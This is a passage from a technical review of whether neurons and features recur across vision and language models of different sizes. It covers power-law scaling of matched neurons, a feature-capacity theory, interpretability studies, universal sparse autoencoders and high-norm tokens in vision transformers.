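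| Sana DiT-1.6B | ViT-bigG/14 | – | ViT-1B/16 |
| Flux.2-Klein DiT-4B | EVA-02-CLIP-E/14 | – | ViT-5B/16 |

In every family, the number of matches $R$ followed a power law, $R = cx^\alpha$, where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Larger models therefore have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total.

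The models range from about 40,000 neurons to 600,000, a fifteenfold increase. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of matches grows by a factor of 15<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 5.1, so the share of neurons with matches falls to about a third (5.1/15) of its original value. For example, if 4,000 of the 40,000 neurons in a small model had matches (10%), we would expect about 20,300 matches among 600,000 neurons (3.4%). An exponent of 0.5 would give 3.9 times as many matches and 0.7 would give 6.7 times as many, so the share would fall in either case.

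The fits are very close, with $R^2$ values around 0.99, but this is less impressive for DINOv2 than for the other two families because its curve has only three points and a power law has two adjustable parameters. The third point is also the ViT-g, whose gated layers contain a different kind of neuron. The OpenCLIP and Pixio curves have five points each, but the diffusion model changes from pMF to Sana to Flux along each curve. The diffusion model also generates the pictures, so the two largest encoders in each family were paired with different diffusion models and processed pictures from different sources.

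When Dravid and colleagues used a stricter definition of a match, counting only neurons in the diffusion model that had partners in two encoders from different families, the number still grew in a similar way. They also found exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 for language models with 100 million to 30 billion parameters, so the pattern is not specific to images.

DINOv3 was an exception. Its number of matches did not rise steadily with size, so a larger model does not always share more neurons with others. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some intermediate representations close to how they were earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suggest that this constraint changes how the neurons divide up features, but they did not test this by training a model without it.

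### Checking for accidental matches

A larger model has more neurons that could match by chance, so the researchers measured how many matches their method would find between unrelated models. They first applied it to untrained networks, using three sets of random weights. It found very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with model size.

The second check used trained models, and the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that each value lined up with an unrelated patch in the other. Each neuron kept the same range of activations, but only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no clear trend.

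The matching rule does not guarantee so few accidental matches. If two models had 40,000 neurons each and the correlations between them were all independent random numbers, any given pair of neurons would have a 1 in 79,999 chance of being each other's closest match. About 20,000 of the 1.6 billion possible pairs would then match by accident. The measured count was far lower, presumably because neurons within a trained model correlate with each other and many of them share the same closest partner. The number of accidental matches therefore depends on more than the number of neurons, so it was right to measure it.

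Shuffling rules out chance as the main cause of the matches, but it disrupts position and content together. Two neurons might match because both respond to the top of the image, and shuffling would remove that match along with matches between neurons that respond to red or to dogs. A third check could swap whole images while keeping every patch in its place, so that any remaining matches would come from position alone.

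When Dravid and colleagues accepted pairs of neurons that were among each other's closest few partners, they found more matches, but the exponent stayed in much the same range. For OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the set of matched neurons was nearly stable by 50,000 images.

To see whether generated pictures distort the results, the researchers matched OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 directly with DINOv2's ViT-B/14, once using photographs and once using generated pictures. For every 100 matches found with photographs, generated pictures gave 93, of which about 86 were the same (an intersection over union of about 0.8). The choice of pictures therefore affects which neurons match, but not enough to explain a fivefold increase.

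### A possible explanation for the power law

Dravid and colleagues attribute the slow growth to competition among features for neurons. They assume that a model stores more features than it has neurons (superposition) and that it mixes the most useful features least with others. A neuron that mostly represents one feature is likely to have a similar neuron in another model, but one that mixes many minor features probably has no match, because another model will probably mix them differently.

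To turn this into a formula, they rank the features from most to least important and assume that importance falls as a power of the rank $r$:

$$w_r = C r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

With $\beta = 2$, for example, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. Each feature also has an isolation score, $s_r$. In the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly, this is the variance that comes from the feature divided by the variance from everything else. If three quarters of the variance in the cleanest neuron for redness comes from redness, then redness has an isolation score of 3.

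The model then divides a limited amount of isolation between the features. Making a feature cleaner helps, but with diminishing returns, so the benefit is $w_r\log(1+s_r)$. The total amount available grows in proportion to the number of neurons, $N$:

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

The logarithm comes from a standard formula for how much information a noisy signal carries. The limit follows if the average variance per neuron is bounded and every neuron has some minimum level of noise.

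At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. Otherwise the model could do better by taking some from one feature and giving it to another. The value of a little more isolation is the derivative of the benefit, so for some constant $\lambda$,

$$\frac{C r^{-\beta}}{1+s_r} = \lambda, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s_r = \frac{C r^{-\beta}}{\lambda} - 1$$

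The score falls as the rank increases and reaches zero at some cutoff, $r_0$. Setting $s_{r_0} = 0$ gives $\lambda = C r_0^{-\beta}$, and substituting this back gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r \le r_0$$

Features beyond the cutoff get no isolation and remain mixed together. To find the cutoff, Dravid and colleagues add up the isolation of all the features before it, treating the rank as continuous, and set the total equal to the limit:

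$$\int_1^{r_0} s_r\,dr = \frac{r_0^{\beta}-\beta r_0}{\beta-1}+1 = \kappa N$$

Because $\beta$ is greater than 1, the term $r_0^\beta$ dominates once $r_0$ is large. The cutoff therefore grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$.

The last step connects isolation to matching. If a feature has isolation scores of $s$ and $s'$ in two models, and the other features mix independently in each, the correlation between its two cleanest neurons is

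$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

Two neurons with isolation scores of 3 would have a correlation of 0.75, and two with scores of 1 would have a correlation of 0.5. If a feature needs a score of at least $\tau$ to produce a match, the last feature to reach it has rank $r_\tau = r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$, which is a fixed fraction of $r_0$. The number of matches therefore also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

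With $\beta = 2$, $\tau = 3$ and a cutoff at rank 100, the first 50 features produce matches. Raising the cutoff to rank 200 doubles the matches to 100 but requires about four times as many neurons.

The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of $\beta$ between 2 and about 1.4. Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ separately, so the theory explains why growth should be slower than proportional but does not predict the exponent. A stronger test would be to estimate how quickly the importance of features falls in a particular dataset, predict the exponent from that rate, and then count the matches.

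The derivation also makes the simplifying assumptions that the models share one ranking of features, that the features are uncorrelated, and that training finds the best allocation. Features in photographs are often correlated, as blue is with sky. Dravid and colleagues simulated pairs of networks and recovered the predicted exponents, but they gave the simulated neurons the isolation scores that the theory predicts. The simulation supports the last step of the derivation, from isolation to matches, but it cannot show that real networks divide up their neurons as the theory predicts.

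The theory also requires $\tau$ to be greater than 1, so that no neuron can be the main one for two features. By the formula above, every match should then have a correlation above 0.5, but the experiments count matches with any correlation. Repeating the counts with a minimum correlation of 0.5 would make the comparison fairer.

### Matched neurons and the rest

The theory also predicts that as models grow, matched neurons become more monosemantic (responding to one coherent feature) and the others less so. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect. It occurs because larger models isolate the most important features better. In the example with $\beta = 2$, moving the cutoff from rank 100 to rank 200 raises the tenth feature's isolation score from 99 to 399. The average score of the matched features doubles, while the remaining neurons have to hold a growing number of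 minor features.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, judge neurons from OpenCLIP. For each neuron, they gave it the 20 images with the highest average activation and maps of where the neuron responded, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. At each model size, it judged five groups of 100 matched neurons and five groups of 100 unmatched neurons. As model size increased, the share it judged monosemantic rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. The same happened in DINOv2 and the diffusion models.

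Dravid and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-5.4, with a prediction task on 500 neurons from ViT-B/16. After seeing a neuron's top 20 pictures, it had to pick out the five of ten new pictures that strongly activated the neuron. It was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which shows that its descriptions capture something real about the neurons. However, the five activating pictures were the next strongest after the top 20, so the task did not test weaker responses, which other things might trigger. The judge also labelled fewer neurons monosemantic when it saw more pictures, although the gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed about the same.

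Selection could explain part of the rise among matched neurons, because a smaller share of neurons match in larger models. If matching tends to pick out the clearest neurons, the clearest 3% would look better than the clearest 10%, even if the model's neurons were no clearer overall. But the neurons that no longer matched would then join the unmatched group and improve its average. That average got worse instead, so selection cannot explain the whole effect. Comparing the same share of neurons at every size, ranked by their correlation with their partners, would show how much selection contributes.

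Stronger evidence that a matched neuron can be very selective comes from a language model. In Pythia-6.9B, Dravid and colleagues chose one matched and one unmatched neuron that both seemed to respond to JavaScript, then used each to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the matched neuron scored 0.98 and the unmatched one 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. This is a demanding test on new data, but it compares only two neurons. The vision experiments include no equivalent test and do not measure the effect of removing a vision transformer's matched neurons.

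### What people make of neurons in larger models

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that some neurons become clearer with size. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understood 767 randomly chosen units in nine models. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then decided which of two new images would activate it more. Thirty people judged each unit.

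With natural images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. Neither larger models nor larger training datasets produced better scores. The ViT and ConvNeXt, the newest designs, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. People's understanding was also shallow, since their accuracy fell sharply when the two new images came from less extreme parts of a unit's range.

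These findings can both be true because the studies sampled different neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues drew about 85 units at random from each model, so most of them would probably have had no match elsewhere. Suppose that 10% of the neurons in a small model have matches and that 60% of those are monosemantic, compared with 30% of the rest. Overall, 33% are monosemantic. In a large model, 3.4% might have matches, with 80% of those monosemantic and 25% of the rest. The overall figure would then fall to about 27%, even though the matched neurons had become much clearer. (These percentages are invented, except that the matched share falls to about a third of its former size, as it would with an exponent of 0.6.)

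The model sizes in the two studies also barely overlap. The nine models in the psychophysics study had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, while the smallest encoders that Dravid and colleagues used had about 80 million. Only two of the nine were vision transformers, and both were ViT-B. The study is therefore good evidence that newer and moderately larger models are not automatically easier to understand, but it provides little evidence about how interpretability changes between a ViT-B and a ViT with billions of parameters.

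A larger survey is also consistent with a mixture of clear and unclear neurons. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar images look. Its scores for single units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores, about as high as the noise in the human data allowed. They used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, but the units within a model varied widely. More accurate models tended to have lower averages. A small group of clear neurons could easily go unnoticed in such an average, but the survey did not separate neurons that match across models from those that do not.

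#### A problem with the two-choice task

The test may also have distorted the comparison. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated it for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range. These images reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so people should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because the least activating images helped them rule out one of the options.

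In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%. But the ViT scored about 26 points above these new baselines, and ResNet-50 only about 23. The original study's ranking of models is therefore unreliable where the differences are small. The automated score probably has the same problem, because it also compares each new image with the least activating ones.

Colin and colleagues designed a test without this shortcut. Participants saw images that activated a feature, with maps of where it was active, and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers, and the researchers chose those that mattered most for classifying particular images. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 80.3 for a supervised ViT-S and 86 for a supervised ViT-B. People's written descriptions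 also agreed with each other slightly more for ViT-B, but fitted the images equally well at both sizes.

This suggests that size may help, at least for features that matter to classification, but it comes from a single pair of models. Differences in training had a larger effect. The ViT-B models from DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP scored between 71 and 79.7, all below the supervised ViT-B and even the smaller ViT-S.

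The best way to check the polarisation result would be to run this clicking test separately on matched and unmatched neurons in OpenCLIP models of several sizes. The test measures whether people can predict what a neuron does, so the check would not rely on GPT-5.4's judgement.

### The missing match between small and large siblings

The power law does not show that a neuron in a small model has a counterpart in a larger one. Each comparison in the table above is between models of similar size in the same row, so OpenCLIP's ViT-B is never compared with its ViT-L. If the ViT-B shared 4,000 neurons with its diffusion model and the ViT-L shared 7,000 with a larger diffusion model, the curve would look the same whether those 7,000 included counterparts of all 4,000 or of none.

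The capacity theory implies that most of them should survive, because a feature important enough to have its own neuron in a small model should have an even cleaner one in a large model. But this assumes that features keep the same ranking of importance at every size, which is part of what needs testing. A larger model could also split a red neuron into several narrower ones. The matching rule would pair the original with at most one of them, so the split would be counted as either survival or loss.

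Dravid and colleagues found that the kinds of shared neurons change with size in language models. In larger Pythia models, the text that most activated matched neurons included more code and mathematics and less ordinary prose. This could be because larger models keep the old neurons and add specialised ones, or because they lose some of the old ones. The researchers did not follow individual neurons from one size to the next, so it is unclear which happened.

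The depths of the matched neurons show no simple correspondence between models either. In OpenCLIP, these neurons were spread over many layers, but their distribution varied with model size, with a concentration in the early layers of ViT-L/14, for example. The orientation curves that Mohan and colleagues measured nearly coincided for models in the same family, so a property of whole layers can vary with depth in a similar way across models even when the distribution of matched neurons differs.

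Comparing models of the same size helps show how many matches to expect between models of different sizes. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared language models of the same size trained from different random starting weights. In GPT2-small, 4.16% of neurons counted as universal, compared with 1.23% in GPT2-medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The difference between the two GPT2 models could mean that the share falls with size, as the power law suggests, but Pythia-160M has a low share despite being close to GPT2-small in size. The paper doesn't settle the effect of size, which would require training larger models several times.

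Matching a ViT-B directly with a ViT-L would be simpler than what Dravid and colleagues have already done, because both encoders take photographs as input and the match wouldn't need a diffusion model or generated pictures. The method has already worked on two encoders, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. It also takes fairly little compute, about 30 minutes on eight GPUs for two models of around 100 million parameters.

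The share of ViT-B neurons with a match in ViT-L would be the easiest result to interpret. ViT-L has many more neurons, so even if every ViT-B neuron matched a different ViT-L neuron, 62.5% of ViT-L's neurons would have no match. As with attention heads, two ViT-B models with different starting weights would provide a baseline. If 20% of neurons match between those two but only 5% match between ViT-B and ViT-L, most of the neurons that recur at one size are lost or altered at the next. The released DINOv2 and Pixio models are unsuitable for this test because of distillation.

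### Colour among the matched neurons

The 2023 paper found shared units for red, skin tone and shading in models that included two vision transformers of size B. The later study does not report how many matched neurons respond to colour. Some of the neurons that passed its test for monosemanticity may be colour neurons, since its instructions to GPT-5.4 list colour as a feature that could qualify, but the published percentages do not separate them from neurons for textures or objects. It is not yet known whether colour neurons are more likely than others to recur, or whether they make up a smaller share of the matched neurons as models grow.

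Correlation over ordinary pictures is also a weak test for colour. A neuron that responds to red and one that responds to strawberries, tomatoes and fire engines would often be active in the same places, so they could be each other's closest match. Varying colour and object separately, as in the tests of single units, would show whether both neurons in a pair respond to red itself.

The five units in *A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* would be a good starting point because they have already passed strict tests for colour in ResNet50, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32. Researchers could look for each unit's closest match in the other two models and run the same tests on it.

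## Shared directions that no single neuron carries

Two models can represent red equally well without having matching red neurons if one of them spreads red over several neurons. Comparing neurons one by one can then miss a feature that the models share.

### Two neurons turned by 45 degrees

Suppose that in model A, one neuron responds to red and another to edges. Call their activations $r$ and $e$. Model B also has two neurons, but each responds to a mixture:

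$$b_1 = \frac{r+e}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{r-e}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Model B has the same two-dimensional space as model A, with its axes turned by 45 degrees. These are the activations for four patches, measured from each neuron's average:

| Patch | $r$ | $e$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, with an edge | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Red, plain | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Not red, with an edge | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
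| Not red, plain | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Red and edges vary equally and independently here, so the red neuron correlates at only 0.71 with each neuron in model B. But $(b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ equals $r$ for every patch, so a linear map recovers redness exactly, although no neuron in model B responds to red alone.

The correlations fall further as a model spreads its features more widely. If model B mixed 16 such features evenly over 16 neurons, every single-neuron correlation would be 0.25 in absolute value ($1/\sqrt{16}$), and a linear map could still recover all 16 features.

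Dravid and colleagues counted mutual closest matches. With no minimum correlation, this rule would find at least one match between models A and B in the example, pairing a neuron for one feature with a neuron for a mixture of features. The counts behind their power law could therefore include some pairs like this one and miss features that no single neuron represents well.

A linear map that combines thousands of neurons can fit a feature by chance, so researchers need to test it on new images. Colour needs another control because patch tokens carry colour information from the start. A linear map could probably recover redness from the early layers of an untrained model, so recovering it from a trained one is weak evidence of what training produced.

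### When the axes themselves should recur

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) work out when training should lead to particular axes and when it should lead only to the same space. They assume that underlying variables $z$, called latents, determine each image, such as how red an object is. They also assume that the class probabilities are a softmax of linear combinations of the latents.

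If the layer that the classifier reads has enough dimensions for all the independent combinations of latents that affect the labels, every optimal network computes

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z)$$

The matrix $A$ mixes the latents linearly, and $\nu(z)$ is a part that the classifier doesn't use. Two optimal networks trained on the same labels can have different matrices, but a linear map converts the part that matters for classification in one network into the corresponding part in the other. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect shared directions, but it doesn't imply that individual neurons will match.

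With too few dimensions, the best network generally distorts the latents nonlinearly, and this guarantee no longer holds. Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold in simulations with eight relevant dimensions. With fewer than eight dimensions, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one. With eight or more, both had almost no error.

The optimal network represents each latent with its own neuron only under stronger conditions. The network must have exactly as many neurons as there are latents, its activations must be non-negative, and training must favour small activations while keeping their variance fixed. The latents must also be non-negative and follow an exponential distribution within each class, so that most values are small.

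A small calculation shows the disadvantage of mixing latents. Take two independent latents, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A neuron that responds to one of them has an average squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2. A neuron that computes their sum divided by √2 has the same variance but a mean of √2, so its average squared activation is 1 + 2 = 3. The other neuron in the 45-degree example subtracts one latent from the other, so its activation can be negative, which isn't allowed.

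In simulations with ten random starts, networks with non-negative outputs gradually came to represent one latent per neuron when the latents were sparse and non-negative. Networks kept mixing the latents if they allowed negative outputs or were trained on latents that weren't distributed this way.

These conditions do not fit a family of vision transformers well. ViT-L has more neurons per block than ViT-B, so the number of latents cannot match both. The theorem also concerns the layer that feeds the classifier, and in a ViT that layer is the final embedding, which can have negative values. Neurons might still align with latents, since Zhou and Klindt show that the conditions are sufficient but not that they are necessary. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a red neuron in ViT-B to have a counterpart in ViT-L.

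Sparse dictionaries offer another way to find individual latents. If only a few latents are active in any image, and no two such sets of latents produce the same measurements, a sparse solution identifies them uniquely. This can work even if there are more latents than dimensions. But the guarantee covers only latents that affect the labels, so it would not apply to a colour that never changes an object's class. It also assumes supervised training, which excludes CLIP, DINOv2 and masked autoencoders.

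### One dictionary for three models

Instead of training a sparse autoencoder for each model and comparing the results, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one shared dictionary on the final layers of three models. These were DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP, which learns from images with captions. The dictionary has 6,144 features, and each model has its own encoder and decoder:

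$$Z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big), \qquad \hat{A}^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_{j} \lVert A^{(j)} - \hat{A}^{(j)} \rVert_F$$

At each training step, the method picks one model $i$ at random and encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ as a sparse code $Z$, in which TopK keeps only the largest entries. It then uses $Z$ to reconstruct the activations of all three models. A feature found in DINOv2's activations therefore has to help reconstruct those of SigLIP and the supervised ViT for the same image.

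The reconstructions were best when the code came from the same model, but codes from other models also explained some of the variance. This is evidence that the models share information, because a code with nothing in common with another model could not predict that model's activations better than their average does.

#### How the models share features

To measure how evenly the models use a feature, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often it is active in each one. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of the total, the firing entropy is

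$$\mathrm{FE} = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

The score is 1 if all three models use the feature equally often and 0 if only one uses it. A feature that two models share equally scores log 2/log 3 ≈ 0.63. More than 1,000 features scored near 1, at the upper peak. A second group scored around 0.6, as expected for features that mainly belong to two models.

Three models can use a feature equally but on different inputs. If it is active on 1,000 patches in each model, its entropy is 1 even if the patches are different each time. The co-fire proportion measures the share of one model's activations that occur on inputs where the feature is active in all three. If 600 of the 1,000 patches are the same in every model, the proportion is 60%. It was above 50% for roughly the 100 features that contributed most to reconstruction, and gradually declined further down the ranking.

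Two of the eight shared features that the paper displays are yellow and blue, which were active over broad areas in many classes of image. The researchers chose these examples from the 100 most important features, so colours are among the features that matter to all three models. It is unclear how common colour features are, and their names come from looking at pictures rather than from tests that change the colour.

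Thasarathan and colleagues also report that features active together more often were more important for reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63 over all features and 0.89 among those with at least 1,000 joint activations. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the number of joint activations and the average activation used to measure importance both tend to rise with the number of patches a feature appears on. Correlating importance with the co-fire proportion would be a better test.

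#### What the shared code can hide

The joint loss encourages the models to share entries, so it could combine features that are similar but not identical, such as red in one model and ripe fruit in another. Thasarathan and colleagues looked for such differences by generating a separate image for each model that strongly activates the same feature. For a "brown grass" feature, some models' images included birds. DINOv2's images often contained larger versions of simple patterns than the other models' did.

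Some features were active only in DINOv2, including several for lines that converge in the distance, so the dictionary did not force every feature to be shared. But the three models differ in their training, and the study does not compare sizes of one model. A dictionary trained on OpenCLIP's B, L and H models would show whether the same colour feature is active on the same patches at every size.

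### Object dimensions in 162 models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared far more models by starting from similarities between images rather than from activations. In the 45-degree example, the distance between any two patches is the same in both models, so this method would treat the models as identical.

They used 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a collection with 12 pictures for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they took the vector $z_i$ that the layer before the output produces for image $i$, and calculated the similarity of every pair:

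$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

They then fitted a table $W$ with 50 non-negative columns so that $WW^\top$ was as close as possible to $S$. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each image belongs to it. One dimension might have high values for animals, and another for round objects. Because every model processed the same images, the dimensions can be compared directly across models.

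Mahner and colleagues pair the 50 dimensions of one model one to one with the 50 of another so that the total similarity, measured by squared cosine, is as high as possible. For example, loadings of (3, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 0, 0) have a cosine of 12/13, so their similarity is (12/13)² ≈ 0.85. Unrelated dimensions can also overlap, so the researchers shuffle the images 1,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the resulting similarities as the chance level. If the chance level were 0.2, the corrected score would be (0.85 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.81. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score over all the other models.

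The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54 and averaged 0.196. The average was 0.030 for random noise and 0.047 between untrained and trained networks, but 0.223 between untrained networks. The images and the network designs can apparently produce shared dimensions without learning, so agreement between models is not enough to show that they learned the same thing.

#### Architecture, training and size

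| Factor | Models compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64, all trained on ImageNet-1k labels | No significant difference |
| Objective | 23 ResNet-50s, each trained on a different visual task | Strong effect, highest for recognising objects and scenes |
| Objective | 10 self-supervised ResNet-50s | Higher for contrastive methods, but not significant after correction |
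| Objective | 9 ViTs trained on the same images, with or without captions | Lower for CLIP, but not significant |
| Data | 12, half trained on ImageNet-1k and half on ImageNet-21k | No significant difference |
| Data | 7 CLIP ViT-L/14 models with different datasets | Less variation than among seven random models |
| Size | All 162 | No reliable correlation (0.08) |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. The evidence is weaker for training objectives than for architecture, because some of the comparisons include very few models. Contrastive models differed greatly from other self-supervised models (by 1.76 standard deviations), but with only ten models the difference did not pass the corrected significance threshold. Further training on human judgements of similarity raised universality in eight of nine models.

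The result for size has two limitations. The correlation pools convolutional networks, transformers and other designs, so differences between families could hide a trend within one of them. Every model also has 50 dimensions. If a larger model shared more features with others but had even more unshared ones, as the power law for neurons suggests, 50 dimensions could not show the increase in shared features.

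The nine ViTs in the table include sizes S, B and L for each of three objectives, all trained on the same images. A better test would be to compare universality across these sizes, using the dimensions that Mahner and colleagues have published for every model.

#### Where colour fits

Mahner and colleagues asked people to label 1,059 representative dimensions. People found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, while 80% of the most universal ones reflected a kind of object or concept, sometimes combined with a visual property. The share that reflected only a visual property, such as colour, texture or shape, was about the same at every level of universality. In a separate analysis without human labels, there was also no correlation between a dimension's universality and how well 18 image statistics, including colour, predicted it.

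At this late stage of the network, visual dimensions are therefore neither especially likely nor especially unlikely to recur. The result is weaker evidence about colour itself, because the "visual" label also covers texture and shape. A model could also have a clear direction for red that is not among its 50 main dimensions for sorting whole photographs of objects.

Agreement was higher in earlier layers. A tenth of the way through the models, average universality was 0.377, and people judged only 3% of the dimensions to be purely about concepts. Colour is prominent at this depth in vision transformers, so it could account for part of the agreement. The averages at different depths are not fully comparable, though, because each depth has its own set of dimensions to match.

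### Two decompositions of one model

A feature may also fail to match because the method that found it produces different results each time it is run. Mahner and colleagues divided each model's similarities into 50 dimensions five times, from different random starts. Dimensions from the same model had a median agreement of 0.84, ranging from 0.23 to 0.995. A dimension that barely reappears when the same model is analysed again is unlikely to reappear in another model.

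Sparse dictionaries can differ much more. Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each of their three models and compared it with that model's part of the shared dictionary. They paired the features one to one and counted a match if the cosine was above 0.5, which allows directions up to 60 degrees apart. Even so, only 23% of the features matched in SigLIP, 26% in DINOv2 and 38% in the supervised ViT, compared with none for random vectors.

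These figures show that two dictionaries can describe the same activations with mostly different features. They do not measure how much two ordinary autoencoders would differ, because the two kinds of dictionary were trained with different objectives. The features most often active in all three models at once were more likely to appear in the separate dictionaries, so they are better candidates for recurrence than the rest.

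Comparing ViT-B with ViT-L therefore requires at least two dictionaries per model, to show how much of any mismatch comes from the dictionaries.

### Sparse features at two sizes

Colin and colleagues, whose clicking test favoured a supervised ViT-B over a ViT-S, also used a separate dictionary for each model, with ten features for every dimension of the final layer. The ViT-S dictionary therefore had 3,840 features and the ViT-B dictionary had 7,680, so the comparison changes dictionary size along with model size. Training a ViT-S dictionary with 7,680 features would show how much dictionary size affects the result.

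To make the models comparable, the researchers used the same 559 images for all of them and tested the three features that contributed most to each model's prediction for each image. But if two features were selected using the same picture of a traffic light, one might respond to the lamps and the other to the pole. People could understand both equally well, so similar scores for two models are not evidence that the models share features.

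The selection may also leave out some colour features. Colin and colleagues excluded features active on more than 10% of patches, which removed about 7 to 90 candidates per model. Some of these could be broad features like the blue and yellow ones in the universal dictionary.

Across all six models, people found features easier to locate when the activity covered a small part of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This could help explain why size had less effect than training, since the training objective influences how widely features spread. Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to model performance, but this is hard to establish with six models. The correlation between how well people's descriptions fitted the features and the model's segmentation accuracy was −0.77, which is far from zero, though not significant.

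### Similar populations with different neurons

Comparing whole populations of neurons avoids the problem of rotated axes but can hide real differences between neurons. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* by changing how a network divides computation among its neurons.

They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. In some of them, an extra loss pushed neurons that preferred the same digit to respond more alike, which produced distinct groups of specialists. The researchers then compared these networks with ordinary ones, using 20 random starts for each. Three standard scores hardly changed:

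| Similarity to ordinary networks | Other ordinary networks | Networks with specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Centred kernel alignment | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Fit after the best rotation | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of the neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

For the last row, Bertram and colleagues treat each neuron as a point defined by its responses to all the images. They then compare the shape of the cloud of points in two networks, including whether it forms clusters. The difference also affected accuracy on heavily blurred digits, which averaged 31.8% for ordinary networks and 28.2% for those with specialists, although both reached about 98.5% on normal digits.

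This is strong evidence that high similarity scores do not imply matching neurons, because the researchers changed the organisation themselves and kept the task the same. For the same reason, the orientation curves that nearly coincide across model sizes do not imply matching neurons. This limitation matters less for attention heads, because their coordinates are arbitrary.

The new measure does not identify matching neurons either. If one network had a cluster of neurons for red and another had an equally tight cluster for stripes, their clouds could have the same shape.

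Bertram and colleagues also applied their approach to a vision transformer, where the standard scores again did not distinguish between two differently organised samples of units. They treated each pairing of a token with one of 768 hidden dimensions as a neuron and kept 2,000 of them. They make no claim about how the transformer organises its units. If the 768 dimensions are those of the residual stream, its arbitrary axes would also affect the shape of the cloud.

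A comparison of two model sizes could avoid much of this ambiguity by reporting how strongly each colour neuron in the smaller model correlates with the best single neuron in the larger one, and how well a linear map from the same block predicts the smaller model's neuron on new images. High values for both would suggest a matching neuron. A correlation of 0.3 with a near-perfect linear prediction would mean that the larger model has the information but spreads it over several neurons.

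## Neurons behind high-norm tokens, which depend on model size

The neurons and directions compared so far all represent something in the image, such as its colours, textures or objects. A few neurons in vision transformers instead give certain patch tokens much larger norms than the rest, and many heads then attend to those tokens. In DINOv2, such tokens appear only in the larger models.

### High-norm tokens in DINOv2

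*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) set out to explain why a method for finding objects worked well with the original DINO but badly with DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots, mostly in plain background areas. The patch tokens at these spots had about ten times the usual norm (vector length). In ViT-g, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% were above 150, or about six of the 256 patches in an image. The researchers chose the cutoff of 150 by hand, from a distribution of norms with two separate peaks.

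The high-norm tokens became distinct around block 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. They appeared in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes (Large, Huge and giant), but not in Tiny, Small or Base.

Darcet and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from ordinary tokens and 22.8% from high-norm ones. But they recognised types of aircraft 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token and 79.1% from a high-norm one. The researchers concluded that large, well-trained models reuse the tokens of uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image.

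To test this, they trained models with a few extra learnable tokens, called registers, whose outputs the model discards. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared from DINOv2, OpenCLIP and the supervised DeiT III. In DINOv2, the registers had high norms instead.

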